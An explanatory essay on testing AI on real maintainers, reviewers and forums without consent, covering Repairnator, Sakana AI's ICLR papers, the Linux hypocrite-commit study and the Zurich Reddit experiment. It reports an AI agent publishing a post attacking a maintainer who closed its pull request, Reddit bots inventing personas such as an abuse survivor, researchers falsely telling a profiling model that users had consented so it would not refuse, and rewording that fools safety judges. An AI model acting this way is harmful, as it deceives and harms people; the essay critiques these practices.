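# Testing AI on real maintainers, triagers and forums without their consent: costs, ethics and norms

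## Why are real maintainers and forums used to test AI?

Some AI developers and researchers test AI systems by sending the output to strangers and recording their decisions. The output may be a code change offered to an open-source project, a security report to a company, a conference paper or a comment on a forum. Each of these goes to a live venue, a working community or service that routinely judges submissions. Some venues agree to the test beforehand, while others learn of it afterwards or not at all. The practice is older than ChatGPT, and an early case, which the researchers documented almost to the minute, dates from January 2018.

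Repairnator was a bot that tried to repair broken Java programs. It monitored Travis, a service that rebuilt a software project and reran its tests whenever a developer changed the code. When a build failed, the bot ran several repair algorithms to find a patch, a small edit that would make the tests pass. It did not use a language model, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots. *Repairnator patches programs automatically* (Monperrus, Urli and colleagues, 2019) gives a timeline of the bot's first success. On 12 January, a build of a project called geowebcache started at 12:28 p.m. and failed two minutes later. The bot noticed the failure at 1:08 and had a patch by 1:18. At 1:35 a member of the research team checked the patch, which then went to the project as a pull request, a proposed code change submitted for review. At 2:10 the project's developer accepted it into the code, said the bug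 had seemed fixed already, and added, "Thanks for the patch!"

The thanks went to Luc Esape, a fictional person invented by Monperrus and colleagues. They gave him a profile picture and an account on GitHub, the site where many open-source projects keep their code, and presented him as a junior engineer in their lab. They considered the disguise necessary, citing earlier research in which people accepted contributions from bots less readily than identical ones from humans. They wanted to show that program repair was "human-competitive", which meant that the bot had to find a patch before the human did and the human had to judge the patch good enough to merge. The team could measure the speed themselves, but they needed the developer to judge the patch.

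Each merge gave the researchers a data point. Over about six months, the bot processed 6,173 failures and drafted 102 patches. The team sent 12 of these to developers, who merged five. For the other seven, some project owners never answered, and others asked for further changes, which the bot could not make. The owners who asked for changes had written their feedback as if to a human colleague.

### Why evaluators want a stranger's decision

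Grading by machine is cheaper, and for code it usually means running tests, which check only what somebody thought to check. During an earlier run in 2017, Repairnator found patches that made failing builds pass, so a score based on tests would have counted them as successes. The team inspected the patches and judged none of them human-competitive, because they came too late or were of low quality. The most common quality problem was that a patch repaired a single faulty input but not the wider bug.

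Much AI output has no test suite, so evaluators often ask another language model to grade it. These model judges pass some bad answers and fail some good ones, yet most evaluation pipelines either treat their grades as the truth or adjust them with rules of thumb, according to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026). People can also game the judges. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critique of the method, cites an experiment in which simple changes of wording led a safety judge to rate up to 100% of harmful outputs as harmless. *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* (Ananya, 2026) reports a similar weakness in tools for vetting scientific papers.

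A judge with no more knowledge than the system it is marking creates a harder problem. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) gives the example of a GPT-based judge scoring clinical text written by another GPT model. The judge may give high marks to errors that the whole model family fails to detect. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) argues that adding more judges helps less than one would hope, because their errors are not independent. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) reports a similar problem with language models tested on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, a tribunal for disputes over public contracts. Their substantive accuracy averaged below 40%, and when another model marked the answers, its marks diverged substantially from those of the human examiners. Newer models would presumably do better on the exam, but the problem would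 remain, because the answers that most need checking would then be at the limit of what the judge can assess.

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check, such as a way to break into a system, which either works or doesn't. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a New York University professor, leads the AI security tester XBOW, according to NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*. He advises against trusting a language model's report of a flaw, and XBOW confirms its findings with fixed, non-AI checks. But such checks can't determine whether a project wants a change, whether the code will be bearable to maintain, or whether a company cares about the flaw.

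A real-world anchor appeals to evaluators because it lets them check whether evaluation scores mean anything. It is an outcome decided outside the evaluation, such as a merge or a bounty payment. XBOW moved towards one in stages, from hacking contests to its own set of 104 benchmark scenarios, then to open-source web applications, and finally to HackerOne, a platform where companies take reports of security flaws from outsiders (XBOW, 2025). The company said the answer it wanted "couldn't come from a lab". It called the companies on HackerOne "the ultimate judges" because they verify the reports themselves.

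The one real merit of this kind of anchor is that the person deciding has no stake in the evaluator's score. But the decision may not measure what the evaluator wants. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, could trace only 35.7% of rejections to a clear failure by the AI agent. For merges, *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of AI-written performance fixes, concluded that "a merge does not show that the fix delivers what it claims".

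### What happens when a submission arrives

A submission to a code project goes to a maintainer, often a volunteer, who has to work out what the change is for, look for risks, weigh the tests, perhaps ask the contributor questions, and then decide whether the project can safely take it on. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, distinguish a correct change from a reviewable one. A correct patch with no stated reason and nobody to answer for it can take a long time to judge, while an incomplete patch with a clear explanation may be quick to deal with.

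Security reports go to a triager, who decides which are real. This usually means trying to reproduce the flaw, checking whether somebody has already reported it and estimating how much harm it could do. Many companies run bug bounties, which pay for valid reports, so accepting a false report wastes money and rejecting a real one leaves a flaw unfixed. *AI Bug Hunter Sets Milestone By Claiming Top Spot on HackerOne’s Leaderboard* (Abdullahi, 2025) says that XBOW's system submitted more than 1,000 reports in a few months. Bounty programmes invite reports from strangers, but that falls short of agreeing to help benchmark a product, and much of the later argument is about how much the invitation permits.

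A forum comment may not get a formal decision. Members argue with it, vote on it or scroll past, and volunteer moderators remove comments that break the rules. An evaluator studying persuasion can treat the replies as the result, as researchers did in 2025 when they posted AI-written comments on Reddit to test whether the comments would change readers' minds.

Peer review is slower and more formal. Reviewers, mostly unpaid, read a manuscript, score it and write down their reasons. TechCrunch's *Academics accuse AI startups of co-opting peer review for publicity* (2025) cites a survey in which 40% of academics said they spend two to four hours reviewing a single study. It also reports that submissions to NeurIPS, the largest AI conference, rose 41% in a year, to 17,491.

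Contests differ from all of these because their purpose is measurement. Organisers set the tasks and the rules, and in many hacking contests software does most of the scoring. An AI entry mainly affects the other entrants, who are ranked against it.

### Permission, consent, disclosure and blinding

Discussions of these tests often conflate several things that an evaluator can do separately, as a test at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, illustrates. In early 2025 Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, wanted to know whether papers written entirely by its system, The AI Scientist, could pass review at an ICLR workshop, a smaller meeting with a lower bar for acceptance than the main conference. The company describes the arrangements in *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025).

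Before the test, Sakana AI got venue permission (agreement from those who run the venue) from ICLR's leadership and the workshop's organisers. It also had approval from the University of British Columbia's ethics board, which reviews research on people before it starts. Reviewers were told that 3 of the 43 submissions might be AI-made, a form of disclosure (telling people that a test is under way, that AI made the work, or both). They were not told which three, a practice called blinding. One AI-made paper averaged 6.33, above the average acceptance threshold, and the company withdrew it before publication, as all sides had agreed in advance.

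Informed consent is agreement to take part, given beforehand by a person who knows what will happen and may refuse. TechCrunch wrote that Sakana AI had obtained the reviewers' consent, but the company wrote only that the reviewers had been informed. A reviewer who receives a notice and carries on may well have consented, but the notice alone does not establish that. Venues, at least, could refuse. Ashwinee Panda, a researcher who was organising a different ICLR workshop, wrote in a post quoted by TechCrunch that Sakana AI had also asked his workshop, which declined.

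Two other companies, Intology and Autoscience, announced acceptances at ICLR workshops in the same season. An ICLR spokesperson confirmed to TechCrunch that neither had informed the conference's leaders beforehand.

Some evaluators skip these steps deliberately because they worry about ecological validity, which is how closely behaviour in a study matches behaviour in ordinary conditions. A reviewer who knows about a test might read more suspiciously or more thoroughly than usual, so the score may not reflect how the venue normally works. Luc Esape was a way to avoid this problem. Sakana AI's blinding was only a partial solution, because the reviewers still knew that some kind of test was under way.

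### Tests, unrequested submissions and everyday AI use

From the maintainer's chair, three quite different situations can look the same.

In a deliberate covert test, someone submits work to learn from the reaction and hides that purpose. Examples include Repairnator, the undeclared ICLR papers, and the 2021 Linux kernel study, in which researchers sent maintainers deliberately flawed patches. The kernel study did not involve AI.

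A submission can be disclosed as AI-generated without being requested. Suppose a company runs its coding agent (a program that writes and submits code with little supervision) from an openly marked account, sends unsolicited pull requests to projects, and publishes the share that get merged. Nobody has lied, and a maintainer who dislikes the idea can close a request without reviewing the code, but someone still has to open it and make that choice.

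Ordinary AI-assisted contributions come from people who want the change, or the credit for it, rather than from people testing AI. They almost certainly make up most of what maintainers see. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) sampled 37,623 pull requests from 2,807 projects over roughly eight months, covering five commercial agents and a matched human baseline. By comparison, Repairnator's team sent 12 pull requests. Researchers such as Kraishan study this traffic by reading the public record afterwards, which adds nothing to anybody's queue. A maintainer's complaint about a flood of poor AI code is therefore usually not evidence about evaluators.

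It can be hard to tell whether an AI contribution is part of an experiment. In February 2026 an account named crabby-rathbun opened a pull request on matplotlib, a widely used Python plotting library, to address an issue marked as suitable for newcomers. Willison (2026) thought the request was "clearly AI generated". Matplotlib already required a human who could show that they understood any new code, a rule it adopted after what its maintainer Scott Shambaugh called a surge of low-quality contributions (quoted in Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece*, 2026). Shambaugh closed the request, and the agent then published a long post attacking him by name. In a follow-up, The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh worked out from the account's activity that the post had appeared eight hours into a 59-hour unbroken stretch of work, but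 he still could not tell whether a person had ordered the attack. The agent's operator came forward only later, and until then Shambaugh could not know whether he was part of somebody's experiment.

### Who gains and who pays

Testing AI on live projects and forums has externalities, meaning that it benefits some people who had no part in the decision and burdens others. The geowebcache developer got a fix within two hours of breaking the build and was evidently pleased. The owners who asked Luc Esape for changes got nothing for their effort.

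Evaluators learn something whether a reviewer merges a submission, rejects it or ignores it, and an acceptance is also good publicity. Intology, for instance, advertised its workshop reviews as "unanimously positive". Meanwhile, the reviewer does the work and bears the risk, which may be a bug that reaches users or, as Shambaugh found, an attack on the reviewer's reputation. Prithviraj Ammanabrolu, a computer scientist at UC San Diego, objected in a post that TechCrunch quoted that AI-scientist papers were using peer review for evaluation when "no one consented to providing this free labor".

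The imbalance has grown since Repairnator's day because code has become much easier to write but not to read. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries and describe the missing explanation, testing and ownership in AI-made code as a debt that the reviewer has to absorb. Their respondents did not reject code merely because AI wrote it, but they wanted, among other things, an identifiable person to answer questions and maintain the change after it was merged. A contributor like Luc Esape can promise this even though nobody is there to do it.

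## What happened in the 2021 Linux kernel study?

In August 2020, Qiushi Wu, a doctoral student at the University of Minnesota, and Kangjie Lu, an assistant professor there, emailed deliberately faulty patches to the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs on billions of devices. It became one of the most debated covert tests of a live venue, though it involved no AI. Wu and Lu wrote the patches themselves, with help from conventional code-analysis tools. People usually date the affair to 2021, when the kernel's developers banned the university and the researchers withdrew their paper. The study matters for AI evaluation because Wu and Lu measured a review process by testing maintainers without their knowledge, as an evaluator does by secretly sending AI-written code to a project.

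### The research question

In *On the Feasibility of Stealthily Introducing Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software*, Wu and Lu asked whether an outsider could slip a security hole into a project by sending a patch that looked like a small, helpful fix. They called such a patch a "hypocrite commit" (a commit is a recorded change to a project's code).

Wu and Lu's method relied on flaws that were already partly present in the code. They studied use-after-free bugs, in which a program releases a piece of memory and then goes on using it, which an attacker can sometimes exploit. Such a bug requires that the memory be released, that it be used, and that the use come after the release. Large programs contain many places where one of these conditions is missing, and a patch of a few lines can supply it. One of their patches was presented as a fix for a memory leak in a function that quit on an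 error without releasing memory it had reserved. The patch added the release, but the code that had called the function held a second reference to the same memory and would use it later, so the correct fix was to release the memory at a later stage. A reviewer who read only the changed lines would have seen a routine cleanup.

Wu and Lu also collected 138 recorded kernel vulnerabilities that programmers had accidentally introduced through small patches, including one that survived for five years. They then compared the use-after-free bugs that maintainers had blocked in review between January 2015 and August 2020 with those that had got through. By that measure, maintainers caught 56.6% of a baseline group but only 19.4% of the bugs that involved concurrency, where pieces of code run at the same time and can interfere with each other. The 19.4% figure is the most striking in the paper, and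 Wu and Lu got it from the project's own history without having to deceive anyone.

### The emails of August 2020

To show that a saboteur could do the same thing on purpose, Wu and Lu sent patches of their own. By their account, they picked three real but minor bugs and wrote two fixes for each, a correct one and an incorrect one that changed fewer than five lines. They emailed the incorrect version to the kernel's developers. As soon as a maintainer replied with something like "looks good", they pointed out the new flaw, asked the maintainer not to apply the patch and sent the correct one. They wrote that the maintainers agreed in all three cases.

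A timeline that Machek (2021), a kernel developer, quoted on the kernel's mailing list shows five emails sent between 4 and 21 August from two Gmail accounts, under the names James Bond and George Acosta. *Retour sur l’affaire des patchs hypocrites de l’université du Minnesota*, a French account of the affair, points out that kernel developers normally post under their real names, but adds that nothing that summer gave anyone reason to suspect a trap.

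The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer security conference, had accepted the paper, and its programme committee (the researchers who select papers) later examined all five patches. The committee reported that three contained bugs and that the kernel's developers accepted none of those three (IEEE S&P, 2021). A fourth turned out to be valid and went into the kernel. The fifth was unrelated to the study, and the authors had accidentally sent it from one of the false accounts. The university counts only four patches, starting on 9 August, presumably because it leaves out the unrelated one.

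The committee also found that developers had rejected the three faulty patches for various reasons, not necessarily because of the bugs. The French account describes an exchange in which a developer suggested a better approach after a week, and "James Bond" replied that he had checked and found his patch unnecessary. If that was one of the three, it barely resembles the procedure in the paper. The committee called the paper's description ambiguous and in some cases misleading, and said the experiments gave no convincing evidence for the paper's main claims.

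The covert part of the study, which caused all the trouble, yielded three cases that are hard to interpret. They show neither that the kernel's reviewers would have let the bugs in nor that the reviewers spotted them, although some developers later said the affair had proved that the process worked.

### Acceptance and the ethics board

When the conference first reviewed the paper, two of the four reviewers voted to accept it and two gave it a weak accept, which put it in the top 5% of submissions. One committee member briefly raised a possible ethical concern, but nobody pursued it. Because all the reviewers were in favour, the committee did not discuss the paper at its online meeting.

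The objections began in November 2020, when Lu posted the abstract on Twitter. Linderud, Torres-Arias and two other researchers signed a letter to the conference's chairs, *Ethics concerns about paper accepted for publication*, complaining that the study had experimented on open-source developers with no sign of ethics approval. They quoted a reply in which Lu said "No, we did not" and described the work as "a regular bug-patching process" that merely split each fix into two steps.

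The university's ethics board, its institutional review board (IRB), heard of the study only after these complaints. In *Clarifications on the “hypocrite commit” work (FAQ)*, Wu and Lu (2020) explained that they had not applied at the start because they did not think they were doing human research. The conference's chairs asked them to clarify the matter with the board, and they asked it for a ruling. The board decided that the study was not human-subjects research and so was outside its jurisdiction. Wu and Lu had the exemption letter by 15 December 2020, nearly four months after the last email. The chairs then kept the paper in the programme.

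The letter is weak evidence that the study was ethical. The board found that the study fell outside its remit, so it did not weigh the risks and approve them. It also ruled after the experiment was over, and the programme committee later concluded that the researchers had given the board too little detail. Wu and Lu cite the letter in the paper's passage on human research without mentioning that it came after the experiment. The university stood by the ruling. Ts'o, a kernel developer, suggested one reason in a comment under LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021): a federal grant had funded the work, and the university might have had to repay it if it admitted that the rules on human subjects applied.

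### The ban, the apology and the withdrawal

Unrelated patches reopened the affair in April 2021. On 6 April, Aditya Pakki, another member of Lu's group, submitted a patch for the kernel's network file system. Edge (2021) reports in *Intentionally buggy commits for fame—and papers* that one developer questioned it the next day and another rejected it the day after. On 20 April Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable releases, told Pakki to stop sending patches he knew to be invalid and accused his professor of "playing around with the review process". Pakki said that the patches came from a new analysis tool he had written, whose sensitivity was "obviously not great". Kroah-Hartman did not believe him and banned the whole university from contributing. He also began removing its past work, starting with 190 commits that he could reverse easily, while another 68 needed a closer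 look.

He appears to have been wrong about the April patches. According to the University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021), the group sent five patches that day in good faith as part of a later project, though the patches were unnecessary and poor. Machek also wrote that there was no deception in 2021.

It was an easy mistake to make, though. The group had publicly admitted sending bad patches to see how the community would react, and now more bad patches had arrived, as Kroah-Hartman pointed out in a 21 April email quoted in ITPro's *Security researchers criticised for project that deliberately added vulnerabilities to Linux*. Five years later, Scott Shambaugh similarly could not tell whether the agent that attacked him was part of an experiment.

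The computer science department suspended the research and promised an investigation. On 24 April, Lu, Wu and Pakki apologised in *An open letter to the Linux community* (Lu, 2021) for making the community a subject of research and wasting its effort "without its knowledge or permission". Kroah-Hartman replied that the Linux Foundation, the non-profit behind much of the kernel's development, had sent the university a list of actions to take, and that there was nothing to discuss until the university took them.

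Two days after the apology, Wu and Lu (2021) withdrew the paper, while the conference's chairs were preparing a vote on whether to retract it. They wrote that they did not want to benefit from an improperly conducted study or have it serve as a model for others. They now thought that researchers should get a community's leaders to approve a study's goals and methods beforehand.

### What the Technical Advisory Board found

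The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board took on the job of checking everything the university had contributed. Its report of 5 May thanked 85 developers for helping, according to a comment under LWN's note. They re-reviewed 435 commits, and Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal* gives the results:

| Finding | Commits |
|---|---|
| Correct | 349 |
| Incorrect and in need of fixing | 39 |
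| Already fixed by later commits | 25 |
| No longer relevant | 12 |
| Made before the research group existed | 9 |
| Removed at the author's request | 1 |

About 80% of the commits were correct, although Kroah-Hartman had at first described the university's submissions as "almost universally wrong". None of the deliberately buggy code had reached the main version of the kernel, as TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches* reported. The 39 commits that needed fixing were honest errors, so the review process had let through dozens of accidental flaws from this one university. Those flaws are probably better evidence of its limits than the three planted patches.

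Many accounts run the deliberate and accidental flaws together. ITPro's headline has the project adding vulnerabilities to Linux, which it did not do. Tom's Hardware attributes the ban to "a couple" of projects that introduced faulty code on purpose, when there was only one. The university's patches fall into three groups:

| Patches | Sent | Purpose | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The "hypocrite commits" | August 2020, under false names | A covert test | Three faulty patches stopped in review; one valid patch merged |
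| Earlier patches | Before 9 August 2020 | Good-faith bug fixes | Mostly correct, with some accidental flaws |
| Patches from the later project | 6 April 2021 | Good-faith fixes for bugs that a new tool had flagged | Poor quality; one rejected within two days, and the ban followed |

The kernel's own developers also confused intentional flaws with unintentional ones. On 29 April, Kroah-Hartman was still describing commits from the university's addresses as submitted in "bad faith". Machek asked on the mailing list whether the developers owed the university an apology too. Cook (2021), who had posted the board's report, agreed that the wording should have separated intentional flaws from unintentional ones, but left it to Kroah-Hartman to decide whether to apologise. The university apologised again that week, and Cook thanked the group for the apology and for the bugs it had fixed in earlier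 years.

The board asked the university to find an experienced developer to check its patches before they went out, and warned that until then its patches would meet "a chilly reception". The board also promised a guide to good practice for researchers who work with the kernel.

### The researchers' defence and the replies

Before they came to regret the study, Wu and Lu defended it on several grounds, the first being that it was safe because the faulty patches never left the email exchanges. That turned out to be true, but Linderud and Torres-Arias said the members of the kernel's core team they had spoken to were unaware of the work and found it difficult to assess the damage. They also worried that the automated systems that copy commits into other versions of the kernel might pick up a flawed patch without its correction. The study relied on the two researchers to prevent this by answering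 their email promptly. When the complaint arrived, the developers had only the researchers' word that this safeguard had worked, because the researchers had concealed which patches were theirs.

Wu and Lu also claimed that their work benefited the public, because users have a right to know about risks and exposing a weakness can get it fixed. They cited a 2013 project in which Lu and others got malware past Apple's app review, after which Apple hardened its system. The maintainers answered that they already knew careful reviewers miss bugs, which Wu and Lu had also called a known problem. Willy Tarreau, a kernel developer, replied in the thread under Lu's letter that demonstrating a well-known weakness was easy and that the kernel needed more reviewers. He said many of the existing ones read patches in the evening in their spare time.

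The programme committee believed that a controlled experiment on a simulated open-source project would have been at least as informative and much less risky. A simulation is somewhat less realistic because participants know the project isn't real, but the live study produced only three ambiguous cases.

Giacomo Tesio defended the study in the same thread. He called it "noble and brave" and hoped for more such experiments, all done without anybody's knowledge, because developers who were warned would prevent the failures from coming to light. This is a serious argument, because a real attacker gives no notice. But it supports surprising individual reviewers more than keeping the experiment secret from everyone who runs the project.

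Wu and Lu's third defence was that they had studied a process, not people. They collected no personal data, wrote to mailing lists rather than individuals, and disguised the code in the paper so that readers could not trace the maintainers. Kroah-Hartman answered that the community "does not appreciate being experimented on". The programme committee never agreed whether this was human-subjects research in the direct sense, but it was certain that the researchers had violated the autonomy of people the study affected.

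The open letter also undermines the defence that the study examined a process rather than people. Lu and his colleagues wrote that they could not have asked for permission because the maintainers would then have been "on the lookout" for the patches. The result therefore depended on how particular people behaved when they suspected nothing. The researchers also held back the three faulty patches until they could get consent from the developers who had replied to them, since publishing the patches would reveal who those developers were.

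Wu and Lu admitted that they had wasted the maintainers' time and said they could not think of a better way to do the study. Their patches were short, which kept the reviewing brief, but they had not allowed for the work that would follow once people found out, when 85 developers rechecked years of commits.

Jan Engelhardt wrote on a security mailing list that he thought television prank shows were a much worse intrusion than the study. Kroah-Hartman (Greg KH, 2021) replied that people in those shows at least agree afterwards to the broadcast, and that this had not happened here. The programme committee also criticised the lack of debriefing, which means telling participants afterwards what was done, why, and how to withdraw their data.

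### What the conference changed

The programme committee published its statement on 6 May 2021, after more than 170 recorded exchanges among its members. It concluded that the paper did not follow the Menlo Report, the 2012 guidelines that set the standard for ethical computing research in the United States. The committee also admitted that it had missed the ethical concern in its original review, and that it had been wrong to let the authors consult their ethics board after the experiment, because researchers should get the board's ruling before they begin.

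The committee promised a standing ethics review committee for 2022, with members trained or experienced in human-subjects research and related fields. Authors would tick a box if their work involved human subjects, and reviewers would have a separate box to flag ethical concerns. A ruling from a university's board would not exempt a paper from this review, and the new committee could reject a paper regardless of its technical merit.

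The version that took effect was somewhat weaker. In the call for papers for the *43rd IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy*, the organisers announced a research ethics committee made up of programme committee members, with no mention of a background in human-subjects research. It would check papers that reviewers flagged and could suggest that the chairs reject them.

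## What happened in the 2025 Reddit experiment?

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a debating forum on Reddit, without telling its members, its moderators or Reddit. They wanted to find out whether the comments would change people's minds. A committee in Zurich reviewed the plan beforehand, whereas the Minnesota ethics board ruled on the kernel study only after it was over. The Zurich committee advised the researchers to comply fully with the platform's rules, but they broke those rules.

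The experiment became public on 26 April 2025, when the moderators told the forum's members about it. The researchers stayed anonymous, and their draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), lists no authors.

### How the experiment worked

The forum has almost four million users. A member posts an opinion and others try to change their mind. When a reply makes the original poster reconsider, the poster awards it a delta (∆), and the researchers counted each delta as a change of view. Deltas were a convenient real-world measure of persuasion because members already awarded them in public for their own reasons.

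According to the draft, a language model first discarded posts that required knowledge of events after 2023. Software then randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the models that wrote the replies saw only the post. In the personalised condition, another model first read up to 100 of the poster's earlier posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which the writing models could use. In the "community aligned" condition, the replies came from a model the researchers had trained on comments that had won deltas.

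For each post, the system wrote 16 candidate replies, and a judge model picked one through a knockout tournament. An account then posted the winning reply, typically about 15 minutes after the original post. The researchers say one of them read every comment first to make sure it was not harmful.

The researchers had set up 34 accounts. Within two weeks, 21 had been "shadow-banned", meaning they could still view the forum but nobody else could see their posts, according to Ho's Washington Post report, *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*. The researchers continued with the other 13. The Decoder, a technology news site, puts the total at 1,783 comments and 137 deltas. The draft covers only 1,061 posts, probably because the bots sometimes replied more than once in a thread and the experiment was still running when the researchers wrote it.

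The researchers noted in the draft that no user had suggested that AI was writing the comments, and they took this as a hint that networks of AI bots could blend into online communities. Members may well have noticed nothing, but the researchers left out that Reddit's defences had caught 21 of the accounts, which was most of them.

### Invented people and a false statement about consent

Many comments relied on life stories that the AI had made up. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reproduces several. An account called flippitjiBBer, replying to a post about sexual violence against men, claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape and said a 22-year-old woman had targeted him when he was 15. Another account criticised the Black Lives Matter movement "as a Black man", and a third claimed to work at a domestic violence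 shelter. The Decoder also found a surrogate mother, doctors, lawyers and veterans among the personas.

None of this is in the draft. The Decoder suggested that the personas were part of the personalised condition, but the researchers describe that condition as giving the models facts about the poster, with no identity to adopt. It isn't clear whether the researchers asked for the personas or merely let them through. Either way, their check for harmful content was a weak safeguard, since it passed a fabricated account of child sexual abuse.

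The researchers also gave false information to the model that did the profiling. Its instructions, which 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes at length, stated that the users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", so the model should not worry about ethics or privacy. No user had agreed to anything. The researchers probably included the claim because commercial models sometimes refuse to profile people, and are less likely to refuse if told that those people consented. If so, the researchers had anticipated the objection to what they were doing and worded the instructions to avoid it.

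### Was the AI really three to six times as persuasive?

The draft's main claim is that the AI comments were between three and six times as persuasive as human ones. It rests on these figures:

| Who wrote the comments | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 18% | 13–25% |
| AI, generic | 17% | 12–23% |
| AI, community aligned | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human users | 3% | 2–3% |

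The researchers ranked the personalised AI in the 99th percentile of the forum's users for persuasiveness, which they said was close to a level that experts associate with existential risks from AI.

Those are large claims for a four-page summary with some figures. The draft never went through peer review, and the researchers later closed public access to it and decided not to publish. Nobody outside the team can check the numbers without the data.

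The comparison with humans has a more basic flaw. The experiment randomly assigned which kind of AI reply a post received, but not whether an AI or a human replied. The three AI conditions can therefore be compared with one another, but the human figure comes from whatever comments people happened to write. Some people presumably wrote only a line or two in passing, while every AI comment had been selected from 16 candidates. The AI also skipped posts about recent events, which people were free to answer.

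The researchers tried to make the comparison fair. They report that the results held after they adjusted for how quickly the AI replied, and were consistent across topics and levels of readability. They also credited a human comment with a delta if one appeared anywhere in the discussion beneath it, which favours the humans. But these steps can't correct for how hard each side was trying. A proper test would have randomly assigned some of the posts to human writers who were trying to win.

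The researchers also excluded every post that was later deleted, which cut the sample from 1,061 posts to 478, a loss of 55%. Posters who stay to argue may be more likely both to leave their posts up and to award deltas, in which case the exclusion would make the AI look more persuasive than it was. The same filter might have raised the human figure too, but the researchers don't state in the draft whether they applied it there.

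Some of the participants may not have been human either. The draft doesn't describe any check that the original posters or the accounts in the human baseline were people. The researchers had shown that 13 bots could argue on the forum for months without any member objecting, so theirs were probably not the only ones. A delta awarded by a bot would not show that a person had changed their mind, and spam accounts in the baseline would lower the measured human rate.

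Even if the numbers are right, they partly reflect how well lying persuades people. A poster who gave a delta to flippitjiBBer may have been moved by the testimony of a survivor who did not exist. Human users can lie too, but the honest ones were competing against a system that could invent a biography to suit any argument.

Profiling was the most intrusive part of the design, but it made no measurable difference. The personalised replies scored 18% and the generic ones 17%, and the two intervals overlap almost completely. The Decoder reported that personalised AI "showed the highest persuasive power", but the difference could easily be chance.

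AI may still be persuasive. The draft cites earlier experiments in which language models matched or beat people at persuasion, though the participants knew they were in a study. The Reddit experiment was meant to measure the effect under ordinary conditions, but its measurement isn't reliable.

### What the ethics committee saw and advised

The ethics committee of the University of Zurich's Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences reviewed the plan in April 2024. The Reddit study was one of four in a project on whether AI could reduce polarisation in political debate, and the only one to involve AI bots, according to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*. The committee called the Reddit study "exceptionally challenging". It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules,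 the university told Retraction Watch in *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025).

It is not known whether the researchers improved the justification, but they did not follow the rest of the advice. They broke the forum's ban on undisclosed AI comments and Reddit's ban on misleading impersonation, and they told participants nothing until data collection was over.

According to the university, the committee's assessments are "recommendations that are not legally binding", and the researchers are responsible for what they do. Yet the researchers wrote in the draft that the committee had approved the study, and they repeated this when users complained. Readers of the draft would have found that reassuring, and they could not have known that the researchers had disregarded the committee's advice.

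The study also seems to have changed after the review. According to The Decoder, the moderators complained that the researchers had moved towards personalised arguments without going back to the committee. The university's public statements give the project's aim and the committee's advice but don't describe the protocol, so outsiders can't tell exactly what the committee read or whether the application mentioned invented identities.

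A plan can drift in this way under the faculty's current rules. The University of Zurich's *Wegeleitung für Ethik-Anträge an die Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät* (2025), its guidance for applicants, lets researchers register several studies together for up to four years, before they have settled all the details. They need to apply again only if a change turns a "no" on the committee's checklist into a "yes", and they are responsible for noticing when that happens. The guidance dates from September 2025, after the affair, and the Reddit study may not have gone through on these terms, but the arrangement is meant for projects with several studies, and this one had four.

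Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, told Horizons in *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) that she would have required the moderators' permission and a debriefing that let participants withdraw their data. She thought that posing as a trauma therapist would probably have disqualified the study as low-risk, but admitted that she might not have foreseen the AI doing this if she had been on the committee. Such studies are hard to review in advance because a protocol can list the prompts but not what a model will write in response. Requiring the researchers to stop and report back when the AI first posed as a survivor would have addressed this better than a longer application form.

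### How the moderators, Reddit and the university responded

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment after they had finished collecting data, as a planned "disclosure step". The moderators then announced it publicly in a post that called the experiment unauthorised and listed the accounts used in it. They wrote that they would have refused if the researchers had asked. They filed a complaint with the university, demanded a public apology and asked the university to prevent publication.

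The moderators did not oppose research as such. In *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, Retraction Watch reports that one moderator pointed to a list of studies the forum had helped with and said the team's offence was manipulating members without asking. The moderators also contrasted the team with OpenAI, which had tested its models on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions without interacting with members.

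The researchers at first defended the study. They apologised for breaking the rule against AI comments but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it, and that people who knew about the test would not have behaved as they do when someone is really manipulating them. They also said their 10 to 15 posts a day were a tiny part of the forum's 7,000.

The university had given the principal investigator a formal warning, but in its initial reply to the complaint it considered the risks minimal and wrote that suppressing publication would not be proportionate to the value of the findings. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the study "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen".

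Two days after the moderators' post, Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, wrote in the thread that the experiment was "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". He said Reddit had banned the accounts and was preparing "formal legal demands" against the university and the team, but he did not say what the demands were.

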